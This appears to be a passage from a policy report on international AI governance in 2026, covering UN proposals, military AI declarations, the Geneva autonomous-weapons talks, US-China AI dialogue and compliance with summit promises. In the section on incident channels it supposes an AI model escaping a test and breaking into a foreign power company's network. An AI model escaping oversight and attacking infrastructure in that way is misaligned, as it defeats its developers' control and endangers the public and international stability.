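At the close of the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres called on UN members to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common safety measures and testing approaches, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't afford these measures. He also wants governments to hear about serious incidents and near misses.

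The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. None of the five declarations in the first table includes verification. In Gan's model of a pause, each country does better by cheating unless there is a sufficient chance of being caught in time.

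Guterres had warned in September that the world could not afford a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). His term ends in December 2026, so the one-year deadline for the framework will fall in his successor's term. He did not settle whether the framework should be a treaty or another declaration, and governments could meet the deadline far more easily with a declaration. The United States voted against the members of a panel that is only advisory, so it is unlikely to welcome independent oversight of its companies.

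Smaller countries also want some control over the models they import. An interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and the summit's co-host, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She agreed and said that this should be a condition of sale. This demand is more modest than global oversight, and a country could write it into its own contracts without a UN agreement, provided the company still wanted to sell.

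The Bridgetown Call to Action came from a summit on safety, but much of it concerned access to AI. Participants urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in building AI capacity in the Global South, and proposed shared regional pools of the chips that AI needs.

### Are rival blocs replacing universal declarations?

Some evidence suggests that governments are splitting into rival groups on AI. China and the United States each lead a group to which the other does not belong, and the American one deals with supply chains. The San Francisco Declaration came nine months after New Delhi, and the Financial Times described it as an effort to protect AI supply chains from China. Beijing regards its signatories as a hostile bloc. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, repeats the foreign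 ministry's view that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form exclusive groups.

Yet the New Delhi declaration had more endorsements than any earlier summit declaration, and both powers endorsed it. The new groups also overlap with the old ones. Japan signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, as well as the Council of Europe's treaty, and joined Pax Silica. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records the EU joining on 25 June, six weeks after it ratified the Council of Europe's treaty and as it prepared to enforce its rules on frontier models. India hosted the New Delhi summit in February and signed in San Francisco in November. Science and Technology Daily itself cites a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that found many middle-sized powers are "joining everything" instead of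 choosing sides.

They can do so easily because the groups mostly have different purposes and demand little. A country can share supply chain intelligence with Washington and attend training courses in Shanghai. This would become harder if one group asked its members to do something that another forbade, such as to stop buying Chinese models. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the American project as an attempt to set a perimeter around the technology, and countries would eventually have to be inside or outside that perimeter.

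Governments still sign universal declarations, but the more specific promises now come mostly from smaller groups. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, where the texts required almost nothing of them. China did not sign the Seoul statement, which included a plan for risk thresholds, and neither country has signed the Paris Call, whose signatories promise testing and incident alerts. This pattern fits Abiri's view that great powers avoid limits for fear of falling behind, but four summit texts and a handful of newer ones are too few to prove it. The American refusal to sign the Paris summit text does not fit, because that text also required almost nothing.

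Signing can still be useful in a trust game, where a public promise might reassure the other side. But if a promise is easy to make, a country planning to race would make it too. Letting foreign inspectors see an unreleased model would be much more convincing, and no government has promised that in any of these texts.

In his message to the Barbados summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to enter a market, which would be another way to give declarations some force. The EU can already restrict market access for models that break its rules, so it could try this without American or Chinese consent. It would first have to decide what outside testing "where appropriate" requires of companies.

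## What governments have signed on military AI

The agreements on civilian AI mostly don't cover military use. Governments have addressed military AI separately through a series of summits, a US-led declaration, and UN talks on autonomous weapons, but none of these has produced a binding rule.

### Three summits, and fewer signatures

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Each summit ended with a non-binding text.

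| Summit | Text | Endorsements | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The first two totals come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by two researchers in Singapore. The third total grew after the summit. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries in A Coruña signed on the day. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45.

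The A Coruña text has 20 principles. Governments that endorse it affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and support clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing, and training for people who operate military AI. They also agree to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", so each government can decide how much to reveal. These practices are sensible, but they put few limits on what a military may build.

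RSIS found that the A Coruña text included only two of the five main recommendations from an expert commission linked to the summits. It left out a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks, and a network of experts to help less experienced countries. RSIS was not surprised by the nuclear omission, because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals. All of them had voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. Even without the nuclear recommendation, most of them did not endorse the text. Britain, France and Pakistan did, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and North Korea are missing from the Spanish list.

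### Why countries stayed out

Several people at the summit told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. In the preceding weeks, Europeans had worried that the United States might annex Greenland. The Spanish list gives this explanation some support, because Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, are not on it. But Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia and did sign, as did Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada, all close American allies.

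Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing policies more concrete than those in earlier texts. RSIS adds that the summit took place months late and lost momentum. RSIS rejects the idea that UN resolutions on military AI drew governments away, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored those resolutions too.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, gave the explanation closest to the race argument. He said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. But the A Coruña text restrains its signatories so little that fear of falling behind is a poor reason to refuse it. Brekelmans also thought that rapid progress in Russia and China made it more urgent to develop military AI and to work on using it responsibly,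 and his government signed.

None of these is an official explanation from Washington or Beijing. Both governments endorsed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration on AI later the same month, so they had not given up on such texts altogether.

### The American declaration

The US State Department published its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, during the Hague summit in February 2023 and revised it that November. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train operators, and test systems for as long as they are in use. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The November version dropped the February version's call for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons.

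By November 2024 the State Department listed 58 endorsing states, not including China or Russia. Representatives of the endorsing states had met that March to discuss how to carry out the promises.

The declaration's present status is unclear. It has no expiry date, secretariat or reporting requirement, so a government can ignore it without withdrawing. The Trump administration's other choices suggest it has little enthusiasm for the declaration. It declined to endorse the A Coruña text, which includes several of the same measures, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy put speed ahead of caution.

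### How the consensus rule works

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The UN talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. The convention restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols that each state can choose to join.

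Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block any decision, from a new protocol to a meeting's agenda. This helps explain why the big military powers take part, since nobody can outvote them.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the convention has not produced a new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The convention's parties did adopt a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

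Experts first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, and the parties set up a formal group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). In diplomacy, an "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to voluntary guidelines.

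The group finished its elements on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 parties had agreed on the basics of how to define these weapons and their use. But the agreement was weaker than the announcement suggests. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards. Turkey also said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding agreement.

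The experts disagreed even over whether to keep the word "lethal" in the name of the weapons under discussion. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists the United States, Russia, China, Ukraine, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea among the countries that wanted to keep it. Others, including Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland, replied that the laws of war don't distinguish between weapons by how deadly they are, and that autonomous weapons can also damage property. Russia and Ukraine took the same side despite being at war with each other, so this was not a dispute between rival blocs.

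### Large majorities in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can stop it from adopting a resolution. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons aren't binding, but the votes on them show how isolated the opponents are. These are the votes in its First Committee, which handles disarmament.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
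| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |

In a mild 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly called on the convention's parties to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, which had supported the two earlier resolutions under Biden, joined Russia in opposing the resolution.

Far fewer countries were ready to negotiate than voted for these resolutions. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. By August 2026, the coalition counted over 70, including 66 of the convention's parties, or just over half (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

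### From "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

The convention's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Guterres and the head of the Red Cross had asked governments to conclude a treaty by the end of that year, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. By then nobody expected a treaty that soon, and the question was whether to start negotiating one.

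In October, 50 states proposed a strict timetable. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), an expert group would have negotiated for 25 days in 2027 and produced a draft protocol that year. Another proposal allowed until 2028, and a clear majority backed it early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to that proposal, but Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors.

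| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
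| Saturday, 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

Supporters of a treaty voluntarily dropped the word "protocol", hoping to bring in Russia and the United States. A protocol binds the states that join it, so dropping the word left open whether the result would be legally binding. Russia then reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The second phrase closely matches the convention's own full title, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow that would let him agree to any negotiations.

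Russia used the consensus rule from the first morning, objecting to the agenda and to the participation of observers such as the European Union. The parties cancelled some formal meetings and talked informally instead. The United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

Two EU diplomats named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as other countries that resisted binding rules, according to a Politico report summarised in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, although both had joined the October call. China, which is not on the diplomats' list, has said for years that it could support a ban, but it defines the weapons so narrowly that the ban would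 cover few real systems.

Near the end of the talks, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. The chair then announced a deal. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The parties will then have to adopt it by consensus, so any of them can block it.

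### What the opponents argue

The United States argues that the laws of war already cover every weapon. Those laws require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. The United States therefore prefers that each state impose its own controls in line with those laws, and that states agree on voluntary guidelines. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it added that autonomy could spare civilians, for example by making weapons more precise or by letting unexploded munitions disable themselves.

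Russia also considers existing law sufficient. According to Jurist, it argued in a 2024 working paper that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, and do so by consensus.

The Red Cross accepts that existing law applies, but doubts that it is enough. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that commanders remain responsible for ensuring that force is lawful, and that "You cannot hold a machine accountable" for breaking the law. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will attack may struggle to meet that responsibility. Hinds also objects morally to letting an algorithm decide who dies, and better technology could not resolve that objection.

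The United States and Russia's resistance to a treaty suggests that they expect it to forbid something they want to keep. If existing law already did everything a treaty would do, they would give up little by writing it down. They could also fear that they would obey the treaty and their rivals wouldn't. That fear is reasonable, because autonomy depends largely on software. An update could allow a drone that once waited for an operator's approval to attack without it, and someone inspecting the drone might see no difference.

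Still, rivalry does not fully explain the American position. The United States was already competing with China when it voted for the General Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024, and it changed its vote after a new president took office. Russia may have a more immediate motive than any race, since it is fighting a war in which both sides rely on drones. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the obstruction largely to Russia, which, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop such weapons. Wanting that freedom is a reason to oppose limits even if no rival is close.

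### Did the talks fail?

The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had agreed that it was enough to keep talking "for the 14th year".

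The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, because the experts are now supposed to write the instrument itself rather than "elements of an instrument". It is still a defeat for the about 100 states that wanted more. But a stronger mandate would not have removed the main obstacle. Even if the parties had agreed to "negotiate a protocol", Russia could still have blocked the protocol in 2028 or declined to join it. The stronger wording would mainly have made a refusal more embarrassing.

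Defenders of the compromise can argue that a text the military powers accept is worth more than a treaty without them. Rules on autonomous weapons matter most for the armies with the most such weapons, and a treaty binds only the states that join. Even voluntary guidelines could help if they led the American and Russian armed forces to test weapons better or keep an operator in charge of more decisions.

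This argument depends on what the powers are willing to accept. In Geneva, the text became acceptable to Russia only after every word that implied a limit was removed. The REAIM summits are also discouraging, because the United States and China each endorsed a modest text and later declined to endorse its successor. If the 2028 instrument only restates existing law, the powers' approval will change very little. The instrument would be more useful if it described specific practices, such as how long a weapon may search for targets without supervision, because other governments could then at least point out when an army didn't follow them.

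Delay also makes these weapons harder to restrict, because armies will find it harder to give up weapons they have bought and trained with than weapons still being designed. Humans still control most of these weapons, if only from a distance, but activists say that drones able to choose their own targets have already struck in a few conflicts.

### A treaty outside the convention

Løvold argues that governments serious about regulating these weapons will have to seek rules elsewhere, and some former military officials agree that states should be prepared to consider doing so. Willing governments could call their own conference, as others did to ban landmines and cluster munitions, or start negotiations through the General Assembly, where a majority can decide.

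Such a treaty would probably begin with fewer members than the voting figures suggest. Jurist cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were "open to" negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment than joining. Only about a dozen supported the one-year deadline. In Geneva, France and Germany already preferred something weaker than a protocol, and they might hesitate to join a treaty that the United States and Britain opposed.

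A treaty without the big powers could still do some good. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute points out that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, so criminals and armed groups could get them. Members could agree to ban sales to such groups and control exports of key parts without Russia's consent, but they could not stop Russia or the United States from using the weapons in war.

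The new mandate makes this option politically harder until 2028, because governments that don't want to choose between a treaty and their allies can now say that the experts in Geneva need time to finish. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) quotes Løvold's complaint that an earlier draft seemed designed to keep the talks trapped in a "dysfunctional consensus process".

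## What the United States and China have agreed with each other

The United States and China develop most of the world's frontier AI, so no limit on it could work without both of them. Their officials first met to discuss AI in 2024. Since then, their leaders have agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons and that the two governments should have a channel for AI incidents. They have not announced any limit on the models either country may develop.

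### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department, while a diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

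The main result of this period came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this point in their published accounts. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and American officials had urged China and Russia to match it.

The Lima statement is not binding, and it covers only the final decision to launch a nuclear strike. An AI system could still analyse radar data and warn of incoming missiles, and a leader with ten minutes to respond might trust the warning without question. The promise was also easy to make, since no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine. Still, the two countries managed to agree on and publish a sentence about military AI while they were in a dispute over chips.

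### Beijing, May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Technology got little public attention at the summit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes it as "lightly" discussed and finds no explicit mention of the technology contest in either government's published account of the meeting. Aboard Air Force One, Trump confirmed that AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chips had been on the agenda. The Next Web considered this more of a procedural signal than an announcement about AI policy.

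The leaders made more progress on trade, including a new Board of Trade. CFR, an American think tank, says the board appears to deal with "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out AI and advanced chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the summit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. But the two sides signed nothing on AI, as Stan (2026) pointed out four months later in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

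In July, Reuters reported that US and Chinese officials would meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, to discuss the risks of frontier models. The meeting would be the two governments' first AI dialogue under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

### Washington, September 2026

On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). According to China's readout, however, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026)).

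Two days later, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This is the firmest result of the three summits because both governments announced it. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that some analysts thought the agreement might matter more than the extension of the tariff truce.

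How far the agreement went is less clear. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the governments agreed only to discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents, not to create one. Greer may have spoken before the governments announced the channel, or they may have announced it before designing it.

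The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reports. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" Trump's choice and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The difference between these accounts is a reason to be cautious about agreements that only one side reports.

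### What an incident channel would do

Neither government has explained how the channel would work, but an example shows its basic purpose. Suppose an American company's model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese engineers can trace the attack to the United States, but they can't tell whether it comes from the American military, criminals or an accident. If they guess wrong, China might retaliate against an attack that nobody ordered. Through the channel, American officials could say which model was responsible, how to recognise its activity and what the company was doing to stop it.

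The Hugging Face break-in makes the example plausible, but a government has to know about a threat before it can pass on a warning. State laws give American companies days to report a serious incident, and those reports go to state governments. Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025, but an AI incident may not count as a cybersecurity incident until it has damaged a network.

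China would also have to believe the message. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to blame the attack on a runaway model. To be believed, a government making this claim would probably have to share technical records it would rather keep secret.

A working channel could lower the risk of war without making any model safer. It would not slow either country down, which may be why they could agree on it. If the race is a trust game, honest reports of accidents could also ease some of the fear behind it, although such reports could not show whether a rival was secretly building what it had promised not to build.

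### Hotlines that nobody answered

Military hotlines are the obvious comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and their leaders used it during the Middle East war of 1967. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China has often not answered when the United States most wanted to talk:

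- In April 2001, before that link existed, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. The American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials.
- In 2021 Kurt Campbell, the White House's coordinator for Asia, said that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room on the few occasions when Americans had used it.
- In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.
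- In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin.

In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military communications. Even so, Chinese officers may stay silent because they can't speak until their leaders have decided what to say. Beijing has also used contact as leverage, and has tended to suspect that hotlines mainly make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast.

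Calls between the two countries have sometimes helped. In October 2020, intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, so General Mark Milley, America's top military officer, called his Chinese counterpart and assured him that none was coming.

An AI channel might work better than the military ones if technical staff ran it and used it for routine messages. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments opened centres that exchanged notifications about missile tests and inspections, so staff were used to answering before any emergency. An AI channel would probably fail in the same way as the military ones if it went unused until the first disaster and staff needed a minister's permission to use it.

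### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. China published a readout the same day, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The United States appears to have published no comparable readout. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), posted that day, promotes an interview Trump gave to Fox News.

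The American account therefore comes mainly from what officials told journalists. Trump told NBC about "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC about an understanding on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

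| Subject | Xinhua's readout | Trump and Bessent in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Xi said the two countries should coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks | Trump said he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails |
| What the guardrails are | Nothing | Trump said they had not defined them |
| Human control | Xi said AI must always remain under human control | Bessent said humans must be involved in military decisions made by AI |
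| Military AI | Nothing | Bessent said both sides agreed that no major operation should start without a human |
| Incident channel | Nothing | Nothing reported |
| Next step | An action plan for the relationship as a whole | Nothing reported on AI |

Xinhua reports that the two sides "agreed" on the action plan, but attributes the sentence on AI only to Xi. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also said Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", without describing any mechanism.

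The United States and China appear to have no joint text on AI. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen, but the summaries by EconoTimes and Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) mention nuclear risks and energy rather than AI. The planned talks on nuclear risks would be a natural place to return to the Lima statement.

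The reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" is the weaker of the two. Even in BigGo Finance's version, Trump said guardrails would be good to have, which is not the same as deciding to create them.

Bessent's claim is more specific, but his wording changed during the interview. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack in which a thousand drones chose their own targets, that would satisfy the second version but not the first. The first version would restrict weapons that both countries are developing, while the second would rule out almost nothing that armies do today.

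Bessent had just returned from Shenzhen, so he was well placed to know what the leaders discussed. But he also called the understanding one of the trip's major achievements, so he had a reason to make it sound firm. China's silence doesn't prove him wrong, since Xi's sentence about human control could cover military AI. However, Xinhua did report cooperation on drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud, and in 2024 both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons.

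Another reason for doubt is that while Bessent was speaking, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. If Trump wanted humans involved in every military decision, his diplomats could have asked to put that in the UN text. They may have been working from older instructions, or the administration may want an understanding with China that nobody can enforce.

### Rivalry at the same meeting

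At APEC on the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, although he accepted that some of AI's harmful elements needed careful management, according to EconoTimes. This can be reconciled with his remark about guardrails, because two countries can agree on a few precautions without accepting global rules. But it leaves little room for the shared governance rules and technical standards that Xi called for in Shanghai in July.

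Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including through data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. In the same interview, he insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI.

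He may be right about that. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements during the Cold War while each tried to build better weapons. An understanding is most likely to survive competition if neither side has to give up much, and the ones reported so far require both sides to give up very little. A limit on training frontier models would be harder to sustain, because each government would have to slow the technology in which it most wants to lead.

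George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that the governments should start with easier subjects such as farm trade, where quick results could "build more mutual trust" before they turned to AI and chips. That trust might depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally, though. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

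### After Shenzhen

Little has followed in public. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. On the eve of the Shenzhen meeting, Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that a risk analyst saw room for an AI security hotline, which suggests that the incident channel agreed in September was not yet operating.

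Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026), the United States had cut back the G20 agenda by July and was presenting the summit as a backdrop for that meeting. But trade may take up most of the meeting, because the leaders still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and decide what to do about a trade truce that runs out on 10 January.

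The two governments could show modest progress on AI by naming the offices that will run the incident channel, defining what counts as an incident and sending a test message. They could also each publish the same sentence on military AI, as they did on nuclear weapons in 2024. That would show whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described.

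## Have signatories kept their promises?

Governments and companies may keep the promises they make in a declaration even though nobody can punish them for breaking them. Few declarations require anyone to check compliance, so researchers have scored it themselves from public records. They have mostly covered civilian AI, because armies publish too little about their tests for outsiders to judge compliance with the military declarations.

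### Why governments score so well

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that meets with the EU, has made promises on AI since 2018. Researchers at the University of Toronto give each member +1 for keeping a promise, 0 for partly keeping it, and −1 for failing to keep it or acting against it. They convert the average to a percentage, so a member that partly keeps every promise gets 50%.

*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) reports that G7 members averaged 92% compliance with their AI promises, compared with 78% on all subjects. But the 92% is based on only four of the 57 AI promises that leaders made between 2018 and 2024. One of the four was to promote retraining for new jobs, and another was to keep exploring ways to share research. *G7 France* (Scott) reports an average of 74% on digital subjects more broadly, based on 22 promises that researchers assessed.

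At the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, G7 leaders promised to make AI a force for "inclusiveness and equal opportunities" at work. Because that is hard to measure, *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) counted governments' actions instead. A government needed four "strong actions", such as funding AI training, to get full marks (+1), while one to three earned it 0. Cancelling such a programme could count as acting against the promise, which meant −1.

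The American entry lists more than 30 events. Some fit the promise well, such as over $100 million for purposes that included education and careers for marginalised groups. Others barely relate to it, such as a grant of up to $458 million for a South Korean company's chip plant in Indiana. The list also includes Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order. The analyst decided that the recent deregulation did not directly undermine equal opportunities at work, and gave the United States +1. A stricter analyst could have noted that Biden's order had a section on supporting workers, and given −1. Most of the helpful actions dated from Biden's time in office, so the score is a poor guide to what Trump would do.

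Seven of the eight members got full marks for this promise. Its wording is so broad that almost any large government that spends money on AI and training would pass.

In the latest round, the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored members' compliance at 88% on each of two AI promises, compared with 80% overall. The promises were to help small businesses adopt AI and to use AI in energy systems, both of which a government that wanted to win an AI race would do anyway.

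Compliance scores also don't measure changes in what governments promise. Kirton counts 21 of the 24 AI promises in 2018 as dealing with risks, but only eight of the 47 in the G7's 2025 statement on AI. If rivalry makes governments care less about safety, they may stop making promises about it, and their scores will stay high.

### What became of the Bletchley and Seoul promises

Governments made so few specific promises at Bletchley and Seoul that each one can be checked. They kept their promise to meet again, and they continued the scientific report. An interim version came out in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed in February 2026.

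The signatories' most demanding promise was to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. Of all their promises, it came closest to limiting what companies could build. The summit's statement contained no thresholds, which makes this the clearest missed deadline.

Governments did better on cooperation between their AI safety institutes. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the network they had promised to expand began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Rudolph and MacKellar report that the American and British institutes joined experts from Singapore in a first joint testing exercise. The American institute had already signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release.

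The institutes' purpose has since narrowed. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security risks, guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments have kept the institutes and the network, but the United States now also expects its institute to help it compete.

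### The frameworks companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made a promise in Seoul in May 2024 that is easier to check. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining how it would assess severe risks and what it would do if a model became too dangerous. Four more companies joined later.

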